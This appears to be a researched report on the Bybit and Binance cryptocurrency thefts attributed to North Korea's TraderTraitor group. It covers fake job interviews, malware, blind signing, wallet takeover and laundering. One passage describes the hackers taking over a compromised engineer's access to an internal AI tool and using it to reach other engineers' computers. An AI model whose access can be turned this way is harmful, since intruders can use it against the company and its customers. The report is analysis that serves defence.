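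A LinkedIn message costs almost nothing, so the thieves lose little if nearly everyone ignores it. The Drift operation took six months of travel and a deposit of more than $1 million, though the deposit was only about a third of one percent of what the operation brought in. Gizmodo reports that Taylor Monahan, a security researcher who helped investigate it, said the depth of the false identities made her think the same people had already got close to other teams. If she is right, some of those operations have probably failed, and the companies involved may still think they were dealing with an ordinary trading firm.

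## How did Bybit's own staff come to approve a $1.5 billion theft?

On 21 February 2025, Ben Zhou, the chief executive of the Dubai-based exchange Bybit, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer. The transaction they signed actually gave TraderTraitor control of a cold wallet holding about $1.5 billion. The thieves had deceived a developer at Safe, which makes the wallet software, and this let them alter the web page where the executives read the transaction's details. Investigators found no sign that the thieves had broken into Bybit itself.

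Most of the public account comes from three security firms. Bybit hired Sygnia and Verichains, and Safe hired Mandiant. Zhou published the preliminary findings from Sygnia and Verichains five days after the theft. In March 2025 Bybit said a full report would follow soon. Bybit has since finished the report but will not publish it, because the details might help other attackers, according to EconoTimes' *Bybit Completes About $1.4 Billion Hack Review, Keeps Findings Private* (2026). Outsiders therefore know much more about what went wrong at Safe than about what Bybit's signers saw and checked.

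### From a developer's laptop to Bybit's screens

On 4 February, a Safe developer downloaded what appeared to be a stock investment simulator, and it infected the developer's Mac. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that Safe's investigators think social engineering was the likely cause. In earlier cases, TraderTraitor had contacted developers on Telegram and asked for help fixing similar projects. The investigators couldn't tell whether it did so here, because the thieves deleted their malware and the record of their commands.

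Few people at Safe had as much access as this developer. Safe kept its web page in an Amazon Web Services account, where staff needed a second proof of identity to log in. The thieves avoided that check by taking over sessions the developer had already opened. They were inside the account from 5 to 17 February, and Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack* says they kept to the developer's working hours to avoid notice.

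On the afternoon of 19 February the thieves replaced one of the files that made up Safe's page. Anyone who used the page could now receive the altered version. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), the new code acted only on transactions from two addresses, so Safe's other customers had nothing odd to report. One address was Bybit's wallet. Sygnia couldn't identify the other, but thought it probably belonged to the thieves, who may have used it for testing.

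Safe normally required several people to check any change to its product. When users asked how the thieves had got past these checks, its product chief, Rahul Rumalla, said only that they had manoeuvred very cleverly (heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*). A simpler explanation is that the thieves changed the code after Safe had reviewed and published it. That would also explain why Safe first said that the attack had not compromised its "frontend", the part of the software that users see. The code Safe's developers had written may have been intact even though the page that Bybit's executives opened had been altered.

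### What the executives saw and what they signed

Bybit was moving ether from the cold wallet to one connected to the internet. A transfer needed signatures from three of six authorised people (Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025)). Zhou, who signed last, was at home in Singapore. He said afterwards that all the signers had seen the correct destination and Safe's genuine web address (Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025)).

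The signers read the transaction on a computer but approved it on a hardware wallet, a small separate device that holds the private key and has its own screen. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) concludes that when a signer chose to approve the transfer, the altered page probably sent a different transaction to the device, then restored the original details after the signer had approved the substitute. The next signer would therefore also see an ordinary transfer.

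This left Safe's server holding the details of one transaction and a signature for another. The server seems to have accepted the mismatch, and Safe has since added a check that rejects it. Once the thieves had three signatures, they could submit the transaction to the Ethereum network themselves. The signatures were valid, so the network carried out the transaction.

Two minutes later, the thieves put a clean copy of the file back on Safe's site. Sygnia still found the altered version stored in the browsers of every computer used for the signing.

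### What the transaction changed

Bybit's cold wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain with two parts. One held the money and a record of where to find the wallet's instructions. The other contained those instructions, including the rule that three authorised people must sign.

The transaction made the wallet run a program that the thieves had written, using the wallet's own powers. The program changed the record so that it pointed to the thieves' instructions instead of Safe's. They had made it look like an ordinary token payment, in this case of zero tokens. No money moved at that point, but the thieves now controlled the wallet and no longer needed three signatures to take money from it.

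The thieves no longer needed anyone at Bybit. They emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or under three minutes, since Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. Half an hour after approving the transfer, Zhou got a call from his chief financial officer, who said, "All of the ethereum is gone."

The wallet held ether and three tokens that represent ether locked up to help run the Ethereum network. The amounts and values come from Benzinga's *Bybit Founder Confirms $1.4 Billion Ethereum Hack, Blames 'Masked' Transaction*.

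| Asset | Amount | Value on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Ether (ETH) | 401,347 | $1.12 billion |
| stETH | 90,376 | $253 million |
| cmETH | 15,000 | $44 million |
| mETH | 8,000 | $23 million |
| Total | | $1.44 billion |

Other estimates range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, mainly because the price of ether was moving and people round differently.

### Why three approvals amounted to one check

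Requiring several signatures helps if the signers are likely to make mistakes independently. Suppose each of three people has a one in ten chance of missing a false transaction. If they check it independently, all three will miss it about once in a thousand times. If they all rely on the same altered page, whatever fools one will probably fool the others, so the second and third signatures add very little protection.

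The hardware wallets should have provided a separate check, because the thieves had not altered them and they received the real transaction. But the devices could not display it in plain words. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) says the most important differences were the destination address and a single digit, which had changed from 0 to 1. The 1 made Bybit's wallet run someone else's program with the wallet's own powers. Some hardware wallets can display these fields, surrounded by long strings of letters and numbers, while others show only a code calculated from the transaction. People in the industry call approving data you can't interpret "blind signing".

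Zhou admitted that he hadn't fully checked the transaction on his device, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*. A closer look might not have prevented the theft. Rivas and colleagues think that reviewing the digit and the data beside it could have done so, but they also found that Bybit had approved a genuine transaction of the same type on 14 January, so a signer who noticed the 1 might still have thought it normal. Trail of Bits considers the change nearly impossible for most users to detect.

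That excuses an ordinary user more than it excuses an exchange moving more than a billion dollars. Bybit also had a warning seven months earlier, when TraderTraitor robbed WazirX's multi-signature wallet, apparently with a similar trick.

Bybit's chief technology officer, Rockman Zhang, says the company did nothing wrong and blames its outside supplier, Safe (FintecDaily's *加密交易所Bybit拒绝公布针对14亿美元黑客事件的完整报告* (2026)). The forensic reports support the claim that the break-in happened at Safe, but they don't show that Bybit was blameless, because it chose to depend on a page it did not control. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) points out that auditors had examined the wallet's program on the blockchain but not the page where people approved its transactions.

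*A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times investigation republished in the Oman Observer, treats Bybit's reliance on Safe, which was free, as the basic flaw. Charles Guillemet, an executive at the hardware wallet maker Ledger, told the newspaper that Safe suited hobbyists better than large exchanges. Ledger sells a competing system to companies, so he had a reason to say that. But Zhou also told the newspaper that he had "a lot of regrets" and should have paid more attention to the problem.

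### The attribution, and how Bybit stayed solvent

Independent analysts linked the theft to North Korea by following the stolen coins, well before the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed TraderTraitor on 26 February. Safe, working with Mandiant, also blamed TraderTraitor. The FBI listed dozens of Ethereum addresses the thieves had used and asked companies to block transactions from them, but it did not publish its evidence that the thieves work for the North Korean state.

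Bybit held as much as $20 billion for its customers, so the theft took about 7 percent of that. Its other cold wallets were untouched. The immediate danger was that customers would ask for their ether before Bybit could replace it. Cryptonewz's *Bybit Sees Over $4 Billion ‘Bank Run’ After Crypto’s Biggest Hack* (2025) reports that customers withdrew more than $4 billion in about a day, which brought the total outflow to $5.5 billion. Bybit also had to write new software to reach money it still owned, because Safe had temporarily shut down some of its services.

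Other cryptocurrency companies helped Bybit. Bitget lent it 40,000 ether, worth about $100 million, without interest or collateral. In 2026, Bitget would itself accuse North Korean hackers of robbing it. Zhou said Bybit met every withdrawal request within 12 hours. The company reported that within 72 hours it had obtained about 447,000 ether, more than the thieves had taken, and had refilled its reserves. By then the thieves were converting the stolen ether into bitcoin.

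### What would have stopped it?

Someone at Bybit could have read the transaction on a computer that did not depend on Safe's page. Trail of Bits describes a version of this check that uses two computers and the hardware wallet and takes several minutes. It calls the procedure unrealistic for ordinary users, but a few minutes is a short delay for an exchange refilling a wallet from its reserves.

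The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests simulating each transaction before anyone signs it. A simulation could have shown that the Bybit transaction would replace the wallet's instructions, but only if it ran on a system the thieves had not compromised. They could have falsified a result shown on Safe's page too.

Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used internal software to check transactions against fixed rules. They also argue that it should have had a simpler wallet that could send money but not run other people's programs. Such a wallet would have denied the thieves the ability they used, regardless of what the signers saw.

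An internal checking service would have needed the power to block a transaction, because anyone holding three valid signatures could submit it to the network. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes giving that power to independent signing systems, which would each work out what the exact transaction does before signing. The paper compares this with European payment rules, under which a payment's approval code is valid only for one amount and one payee. Bybit's signatures were also valid only for one exact transaction, but the signers had no reliable way to read which transaction they were signing.

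To protect Bybit, a delay on withdrawals would also have had to cover changes to the wallet's own rules. The Wilson Center says a delay on large withdrawals would have given Bybit time to review the transaction and freeze the funds. But the transaction the executives signed didn't withdraw any money. It replaced the wallet's instructions, which would have removed any delay or limit written into the old ones. Drift also lacked a delay on rule changes a year later. Splitting the money among several wallets with separate signers would have limited the loss even if every other check had failed.

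Monitoring might also have helped. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) criticises Bybit for not monitoring its approval process for unusual behaviour in real time. A system that checked only who was signing, and when, would have found three authorised people making a transfer they had planned. To detect the theft, it would have had to check what the transaction did, and even then the January transaction might have made this one look acceptable.

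### What the industry has changed

After the theft, Safe rebuilt its systems and replaced its staff's login credentials. In June 2025 Bybit announced more security audits and stronger protection for its wallets (Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025)). Outsiders can't easily judge how much safer either company has become, because most of the public descriptions come from the companies themselves.

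The broadest change so far is a standard called Clear Signing, meant to end blind signing on Ethereum. Ledger began the work. In May 2026, Bruikman (2026) announced in *Clear Signing* that the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the blockchain's development, would look after the standard's public registry. Software developers write plain descriptions of what their programs' transactions do, and outside reviewers vouch for the descriptions. A hardware wallet can then display a sentence such as "swap 0.5 ETH for at least 800 USDC" instead of a string of digits.

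The standard is voluntary, and each wallet maker decides which descriptions to trust. Catenaa notes that a misleading description could still fool a signer. The Bybit thieves had written a new program that no reviewer would have vouched for, so the executives' devices would probably have had no trusted description to show. Its absence would have protected the money only if the executives had a rule of refusing any transaction without one.

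Clearer screens also help only if a person looks at them. When thieves robbed Binance in October 2026, the exchange's own systems signed the transactions automatically (Donnelly, 2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*).

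## How did a fake job interview lead to the $6.3 billion Binance theft?

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. They had infected one engineer's computer during a fake job interview in September. From there they reached the system that signs Binance's payments and made it sign transfers to them. They didn't need anyone at Binance to approve the transfers, unlike at Bybit, where three executives had to approve the transaction that gave hackers control of the wallet.

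Almost all public information about the break-in comes from Binance. Its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, appeared within hours and mentioned a single engineer's laptop. On 3 November the company published a much longer report, which describes three engineers' computers, an internal AI tool and five months of work by the hackers. Binance calls the engineers A, B and C. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the most detailed summary of the longer report.

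### A search advertisement

Engineer A helped run Binance's wallet systems. In June he searched for Homebrew, a popular program for installing other software on a Mac, and clicked on an advertisement that led to a copy the hackers had tampered with. The advertisement put the fake copy above the real one in the search results, according to a person familiar with the incident cited in Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

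According to *North Korea used LinkedIn, fake job interviews to trick Binance engineer* (Roberts, 2026), Binance told reporters that A had not used the company's regular channels for software. He mistakenly trusted the advertisement, and his work computer did not block the installation. Binance then detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed his credentials, but the hackers had already learned what A did and who else worked on the wallets.

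The hackers probably didn't need this information for their next step. Engineer B's profile on a job site mentioned Binance, so a fake recruiter could have found him without data from A's computer. The names were more useful in October, when the hackers had to choose which computers to attack next. Binance had treated the June infection as fixed, but with hindsight it was a reason to expect another attempt on A and to keep his most powerful credentials off his laptop.

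### The invented employer

In September a supposed project director contacted B, who was looking for a new job. The incident report describes the platform only as a legitimate job-hunting site, but Roberts reports that Binance executives named it as LinkedIn. B first spoke to a human resources representative, who shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win his trust. His second interview was a video call with the company's chief executive, but both the executive and the company were fake.

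Near the end of that call, the interviewer told B to download a test assignment onto his work computer. The assignment contained malware that ran during setup. The malware replaced part of a legitimate programming tool with a malicious version, and the computer's security software did not detect it.

Hackers had used almost the same trick on the Ginco employee in 2024. B believed the invented company was real, as many careful people might have after two interviews. His more expensive mistake was running a stranger's code on his employer's computer. If he had used his own computer, the hackers could still have robbed him, but they probably wouldn't have gained a route into Binance's internal tools.

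Binance forbids staff whose jobs don't involve dealing with the public from keeping LinkedIn profiles, a rule that might have helped. A spokesperson declined to tell Roberts whether B had broken it. Such a rule makes employees harder to find, but it is likely to fail with those looking for another job, because they want recruiters to find them.

Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that employers should expect staff to attend interviews during working hours and should limit what a work laptop can download and run. He conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting their work.

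The hackers needed B to accept the assignment more than they needed any other step in Binance's account, because everything they did in October started from B's computer. If B had refused, they would have had to deceive someone else at the company first.

EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026) reports that the Security Alliance, a group of cryptocurrency security specialists, later estimated that the hackers broke in in September, roughly eight weeks before the theft. This agrees with Binance's account of B and means an infected computer probably went unnoticed inside the company for most of two months.

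### The internal AI tool

On 20 October the hackers used B's computer to get into an AI tool that Binance had built or set up for its own staff. They used the tool to take control of two more computers, which belonged to A and to Engineer C, who wrote wallet software.

It is unclear what the tool did or how it let the hackers move between computers. Companies often let AI tools read code and run programs for the staff who use them. If a tool has that access on several engineers' machines, an intruder who controls it can reach everything the tool can. That would explain the events of 20 October, though Binance hasn't confirmed it. Binance rebuilt the tool and its access controls after the theft, which suggests that B's computer could reach far more through the tool than B's job required.

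The hackers don't seem to have deceived anyone at this stage. Whoever set the tool's level of access had shown poor judgement earlier, and no technical control stopped one user's computer from reaching two others through it. Binance also didn't notice the intrusion for nine days, although in June it had caught the infection on A's previous computer.

Without the tool, the hackers might still have reached the wallet team by tricking A again, since they knew his role, or by messaging C from B's account. Either approach would have taken time and, unlike using the tool, risked a suspicious colleague reporting them.

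### Getting the signatures

A's computer stored a deployment token, a credential that let its holder install programs on Binance's servers. Between 17:15 and 19:56 UTC on 29 October, the hackers logged in to C's computer and used A's stolen credentials to install a container, a self-contained package of software. They then ran a script that attacked the wallet-signing service.

The service signs payments automatically with the hot wallets' private keys, because people could not approve every customer's withdrawal. Reuters' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026) reports that Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, said the hackers manipulated this system to get their payments past the normal approval controls.

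The weakness was that one engineer's stored credential was enough to install new software that could reach the signing service. No employee made a wrong decision that evening. Requiring approval from a second engineer on the same small team might not have stopped the hackers, because they already controlled two wallet engineers' computers. An hourly limit on payments from the wallets, enforced by a separate system that A's token could not control, would have protected the money better.

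The hackers needed the token to carry out the theft this way, but they might have found another way, since they had nine days to search the computers of people who worked on the wallets.

The hackers had also been preparing outside Binance. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* gives a timeline by TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency. About 36 hours before the theft, the main operator received three small payments from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins come from. About four hours before the theft, the hackers tested their code on a wallet. Both came before the 17:15 login to C's computer, so the hackers seem to have been confident by then that they could get Binance's signatures.

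### How the money left

| Time on 29 October (UTC) | What the hackers took |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | 233.46 million XRP from five hot wallets |
| From about 20:10 | About 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP from wallets on Solana and Optimism |
| 20:20 | 18,270 bitcoin |
| Afterwards | 612.7 million USDT and 46.4 million TRX from a wallet on Tron |
| 23:56 | Last unauthorised transfer |

The XRP that disappeared in four minutes was a small part of the loss, though many news stories led with it. Basis Desk's *DPRK Fake Interview Scheme Behind Binance Hack* (2026) lists XRP at $1.28 on 3 November, which makes the stolen XRP worth about $300 million, or less than 5 percent of the total. The stolen bitcoin was worth about $1.4 billion. TRM Labs says most of the money left in about 20 minutes.

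Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that on Ethereum, the hackers submitted validly signed authorisations that let a Binance hot wallet run a program they had written. They then used the program to send themselves the wallet's contents. The Bybit thieves had also made a wallet run their own program. Most of the other Binance wallets appear to have sent the money in ordinary signed transfers.

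The Ethereum method probably explains why the theft went on for nearly four hours. Binance suspended withdrawals after an internal alert about large transfers, but Reuters reports that this could not stop all the transfers. A wallet with permission to run the thieves' program runs it directly on the blockchain, bypassing the exchange's withdrawal system. Binance therefore had to cancel the permissions, but it had no procedure for that and had to create one during the attack.

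### Why the hackers didn't need a private key

Binance said on 30 October that it had found no evidence of a private key leak. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) also points to a compromise of the system that signs for the hot wallets. Blockchain records can't confirm this, because a signature looks the same whether an intruder made it with a stolen key or got the signing system to make it. The case against a key leak therefore rests mainly on Binance's own investigation.

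If this account is right, keeping the keys secret did little to protect the money. Bangladesh Bank had the same problem in 2016, when the false payment orders came from its real SWIFT system. An intruder who can give orders to the system that holds the key can do most of what the key allows, for as long as the access lasts. The main difference is that Binance could cut the hackers off by removing their access and cancelling the permissions, whereas with stolen keys they could have kept spending from those wallets indefinitely.

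### Why the published figures differ

Binance put the loss at about $6.3 billion. According to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026), TRM Labs valued the coins at $6.36 billion when they moved and $6.23 billion at the time of its report. Chainalysis put the figure at about $6.4 billion. These estimates differ by less than 3 percent, and falling prices and rounding could account for nearly all of the difference. Binance also said it had set aside $6.34 billion of its own money to cover the loss.

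Counts of the blockchains involved vary more. TRM Labs, which traced the coins, counted ten. Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, gives 20, alongside TRM's total of $6.36 billion and its estimate of 20 minutes. Ten is the safer number because it comes directly from TRM, and the 20 may be a slip.

By any of these figures, the theft was more than four times the size of the Bybit theft. Elliptic, a British company that also traces cryptocurrency, told Reuters it was almost certainly the largest known theft of any kind.

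### Customers and withdrawals

Binance has 335 million registered users and held about $162.8 billion for customers, according to its 2025 annual report. The hackers took about 4 percent of that. Bybit had lost a larger share, about 7 percent, so Binance was better able to absorb the loss.

Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals on the night of the theft and promised to cover all losses from an emergency fund and its own money. Withdrawals stayed closed for about 48 hours. Roberts writes that they resumed on Saturday, 31 October, while Stone (2026) writes in *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* that they reopened in stages from 1 November, starting with bitcoin. The dates may differ only because of time zones.

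Stone reports that customers had withdrawn a net $4.72 billion by 3 November, roughly 3 percent of what Binance held. That was a smaller share than at Bybit, where customers withdrew about a fifth in a day. Still, withdrawals on this scale help explain why an exchange of Binance's size keeps billions of dollars in hot wallets.

Binance had replaced 98 percent of the stolen coins by 3 November and was still buying the rest, mostly less common currencies. Before the theft, its published proof of reserves had shown that its wallets held more than enough coins to cover every customer's balance. Binance promised to update the proof once it had finished its repairs.

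People who held cryptocurrency elsewhere also lost money for a while. Bitcoin fell to a six-week low of $76,368 and ether to a two-month low of $2,178 before the market steadied. BNB, a token Binance customers can use to pay its fees, dropped 6.2 percent in a day.

According to Binance, the hackers emptied wallets that belonged to the exchange, so a customer with perfect security was no safer than anyone else. That account does not support what Kathryn Westmore of UK Finance, a banking trade body, told Newsweek, which was that the security of users' devices would have influenced whether the hackers targeted their wallets. Westmore also gave a sounder warning, saying she expected fraudsters to contact worried customers and offer to recover their money for a fee.

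### Who did it?

TRM Labs blamed TraderTraitor "with high confidence" on the day of the theft, before Binance had explained how the hackers got in. Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) quotes TRM Labs as saying that several features matched earlier North Korean thefts, including the one from Bybit. One was the hackers' ability to make the exchange's wallets send out all their funds. Chainalysis named the same group the next day, based on how the coins moved in the hours after the theft.

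A similar method is fairly weak evidence by itself, because investigators had described the Bybit theft in detail and other capable thieves could have learned from it. Stolen coins passing through addresses the group had used before would be stronger evidence. The two companies also worked from the same public ledgers, so their agreement is less convincing than if each had separate evidence.

The FBI accused North Korea of the theft on 31 October, after working with the Secret Service and the US tax authority's criminal investigators. The FBI identified the activity as TraderTraitor and listed addresses that it said the hackers controlled, so that companies could block them. Greig reports that the Secret Service made the same accusation that weekend. As with the Bybit theft, the public has had to take the link to the North Korean state largely on trust.

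Binance's report, published three days later, strengthens the case against North Korea. The fake recruiter matches the FBI's account of the DMM Bitcoin theft, and the investigators who blamed TraderTraitor did so before Binance published that detail. But Citrine Sleet has used the same lure, so the match is better evidence of North Korean involvement than of which group was responsible.

North Korea denied responsibility on 2 November, the day before Binance published its report. The FBI's accusation is probably correct, given the method, the movement of the coins and the lack of any other named suspect, but outsiders can check only part of the evidence.

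### The 57 attempts that Binance stopped

Binance says it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and several other news reports repeat the number. DTEX researcher Michael Barnhart told Reuters the number showed that Binance was "just getting barraged".

Nobody outside Binance knows what the company counted as a threat, so the 57 threats and one success don't show that the hackers succeed once in 58 attempts, or 1.7 percent of the time. A threat could be a message from a fake recruiter, an infected computer or a campaign against a dozen employees. The 57 could reasonably include the June infection, because Binance detected it and removed the malware, but that infection still gave the hackers information about the wallet team.

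The number also leaves out any attempt that Binance never noticed, such as a recruiter's message that an engineer ignored and didn't report. Decrypt's *North Korean Hackers Try to Get Hired at Binance Every Day*, based on an interview with the company's security chief, Jimmy Su, describes attempts made through job applications. If North Koreans apply daily, a full count for 2026 would run to hundreds. Including these missing attempts would lower the success rate below 1.7 percent. But some of the 57 may have been made by ordinary criminals, and several may have belonged to the same operation, which would make the rate higher.

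Even a reliable rate for Binance would be weak evidence about other companies. The hackers may try harder at the largest exchange, and its defences are probably better than most.

Basis Desk, in an AI-written summary of Chainalysis research, reports that dozens of earlier fake-interview thefts brought in $14.3 million over 18 months. This count includes only successes, so it doesn't show how often attempts succeed either. The Binance theft yielded about 440 times that total. Even if every attempt cost as much as the $1 million deposit in the Drift operation, $6.3 billion would pay for about 6,000 failures.

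## How much of the stolen cryptocurrency can North Korea spend?

North Korea has probably kept most of what it stole from Bybit, perhaps $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion of the $1.44 billion. It is likely to keep a smaller share of the $6.3 billion stolen from Binance, though still more money than it kept from Bybit. Companies froze about $2.85 billion of the Binance money, and selling the rest could bring in $2.8 billion to $3.1 billion. These are rough estimates, because the brokers who buy stolen coins don't publish what they pay.

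### From stolen coins to usable money

The thieves first try to exchange any tokens that a company can freeze. After the Binance theft, the FBI saw them converting the coins mainly into ether, Greig reports. Most of the Bybit haul was already ether, and the thieves converted 86 percent of that into bitcoin within a month, according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*. Once the money is in ether or bitcoin, only a service that it passes through can block it.

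They also spread the money over many wallets. In the first days after the Binance theft, Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and about 40,000 transactions, with money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Pierce Vaughn, an investigator at Chainalysis, told Greig that the thieves had set up the next steps in advance, to run as soon as a wallet received money. A patient investigator can still follow all these transfers. The speed mainly helps the thieves get past exchanges that check a wallet only once, because stolen money may arrive a few hours after the check.

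The launderers then put some of the money through coinjoins, which combine coins from several sources in one transaction so that outsiders can't easily tell whose coins went where. They still have to sell the coins afterward. Elliptic traced $342 million of the Binance money to coinjoins, most of it through a service coordinated by someone known only as Kruw, according to *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a Reuters story republished by AsiaOne.

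The buyers are often Chinese brokers who deal directly with their customers. Lawfare's *The World's Underground Bankers* describes them exchanging stolen coins for ordinary currency or physical commodities. Owen and També (2026) interviewed 25 investigators, bankers and exchange staff for *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity*, their paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They found that some brokers keep cash in many currencies and hand it over in person, so the money may never pass through a bank. Elliptic told them that some coins stolen from WazirX went into private deals on two Chinese-language marketplaces on Telegram. Those deals may have been swaps for cash, but their terms are secret.

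North Korea may also be able to spend some coins without a broker first turning them into cash. In March 2025 Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told CoinDesk (2025) that, as far as the company knew, North Korea had never paid for anything abroad in cryptocurrency. Seven months later the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reported that North Korea had used stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and for copper, which goes into munitions. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) highlights this finding, which rests on intelligence that outsiders can't check but is later and more specific than Redbord's remark.

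### Selling the risk along with the coins

Michael Barnhart, a researcher at DTEX, thinks TraderTraitor does little of the laundering itself. He told Greig that the group passes stolen coins straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. Barnhart says the launderers then carry the whole risk of the coins being frozen, and people who think they are watching North Korea move the money are "actually just watching Chinese launderers at work". He says other North Korean teams, including CryptoCore, hand over their coins more slowly.

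Investigators who worked on the Bybit case told Owen and També that Chinese organised crime groups laundered the stolen coins and gave cash back to TraderTraitor. Once outsiders take over, exchanges also see logins from different devices, and the coins start to mix with the proceeds of unrelated scams.

It is less certain when North Korea sells the coins. Elliptic believes they often change hands on the Bitcoin blockchain, which would mean North Korea still owned much of the Bybit money during the weeks it spent turning ether into bitcoin. Barnhart's description of an immediate sale fits poorly with this, unless the buyer and seller agree on a price at the start and settle later.

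A freeze costs North Korea money only if it happens before the sale, or if the price depends on how much the launderers manage to sell. A launderer who had bought the entire Binance haul on the first night at 20 percent below its value would have paid about $5 billion for coins, only $3.45 billion of which could still be moved. No experienced criminal would accept that risk without a much lower price. The launderers may take the loss from a particular freeze, as Barnhart says, but they can charge North Korea for the risk in advance by paying less for the coins.

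### Why so much of the Binance money stopped moving

Companies and investigators froze or seized only about 3 percent of the cryptocurrency stolen from Bybit, or a little over $40 million, compared with about 45 percent of what was stolen from Binance. The main reason for the difference is that nearly four-fifths of the Bybit money was ether, while Binance's hot wallets held large amounts of stablecoins for customers' withdrawals.

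White estimated the day after the theft that about $2.4 billion of the frozen Binance money was in the dollar stablecoins USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. An issuer can destroy frozen tokens and create new ones for the victim, which amounts to a full recovery. Other services, most of them unnamed at the time, had frozen about another $600 million.

Exchanges hold the coins they freeze, so they can usually return them. Services that never take custody can do less. The operators of a blockchain, for example, may refuse to process transactions from an address, but the coins stay in a wallet that only the thief can open. White expects some of the Binance money to become unusable to both sides, so that Binance loses more than North Korea gains.

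Speed also helped. The Secret Service said it was working with cryptocurrency companies to freeze the money within minutes. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, the banks had a weekend and a public holiday to act, and the $81 million still left the Philippine accounts.

A freeze at an exchange can also fail if the launderers talk an employee into lifting it, much as the thieves deceive staff to get into companies. An employee of one cryptocurrency company told Owen and També that a customer may now send 50 to 70 complaints about a single held payment, claiming that the money was a gift or an inheritance and that no receipt exists. In another case, a woman in the Philippines who had been paid to pass an exchange's identity checks pressed the exchange on North Korea's behalf to release money.

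### Frozen, seized, forfeited and returned

Most of the frozen Binance money has not gone back to Binance. News reports often treat four different legal and practical stages as the same.

| Stage | What it means | Binance money by 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The thief can't move it | $2.7 billion to $2.85 billion |
| Seized or restrained | A court has authorised the US government to take it or to stop anyone else from disposing of it | Over $1.2 billion |
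| Subject to forfeiture | The government has asked a court to take ownership away from the thieves for good | Over $1.1 billion |
| Returned | Binance has it back | About $28 million |

Adding these amounts together would count the same coins several times. Greig points out that the $1.2 billion the Justice Department announced on 12 November was part of the $2.7 billion already frozen. The forfeiture case that followed on 23 November concerns the same restrained assets. Forfeiture would let the government pass the money to Binance, but the case has only begun.

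The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) also reports that the United States has helped to freeze, seize or return a total of $2.9 billion. This figure combines all three categories, so it can't show how much Binance has recovered. The slightly different figures for frozen money probably reflect different dates and coin prices.

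The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) reports the first confirmed return of frozen money, on 2 December. BitGo, which issues the stablecoin USD1 for a company backed by the Trump family, moved about 27.8 million of the tokens from a wallet linked to the hackers to one belonging to Binance. This was about 1 percent of the frozen money. BitGo did not need the hackers' private key because the token's program lets the issuer move frozen tokens. A court in Abu Dhabi has also granted Binance a freezing order.

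The first of these stages, freezing the money, matters most for North Korea's budget. Even if Binance never gets the money back, the regime cannot spend it unless somebody lifts the freeze.

### Can a decentralised service refuse stolen money?

Launderers rely heavily on services that no single company runs. ZeroShadow, a company that helps victims trace stolen coins, calculated that 95 percent of the Bybit money passed through such services. The best known is THORChain, a network of independently run computers that lets people swap coins on one blockchain for coins on another without showing identification. Chainalysis and Elliptic estimate that more than $600 million of the Binance money had gone through it by late November, though Elliptic warns that some of the money may have passed through twice and been counted each time.

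When the FBI listed the thieves' addresses on 31 October, it asked the operators of THORChain's computers, among others, to block them, but it had no court order behind the request. Several other platforms answered that they were decentralised and couldn't stop anyone from trading, Greig reports. THORChain's website says that it does not "censor" transactions, which describes its policy more than what it is able to do. According to Mehta's *Bitget Hacker Swaps Ethereum For Bitcoin As THORChain Rejects Plea* (2026), THORChain had already refused a request in September from the exchange Bitget to freeze stolen coins, by which time the thief had swapped $6.3 million of ether for bitcoin.

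By coincidence, THORChain did stop most of its trading on the day of the FBI's request. 品傳媒's *THORChain修復區塊重組漏洞 恢復多數跨鏈交換、RUNE單日漲15%* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, attributes the halt to a brief disagreement among Ethereum's computers, which erased a deposit of 10 ether that THORChain had already recorded. THORChain refunded the deposit anyway, leaving it 10 ether short, and an automatic safeguard then paused swaps on most of the blockchains it serves. By 4 November, swaps were running normally on 10 of the 13, and the operators were restarting each one as they judged it safe. Chainalysis said the outage kept everyone, including the launderers, from using most of THORChain's routes.

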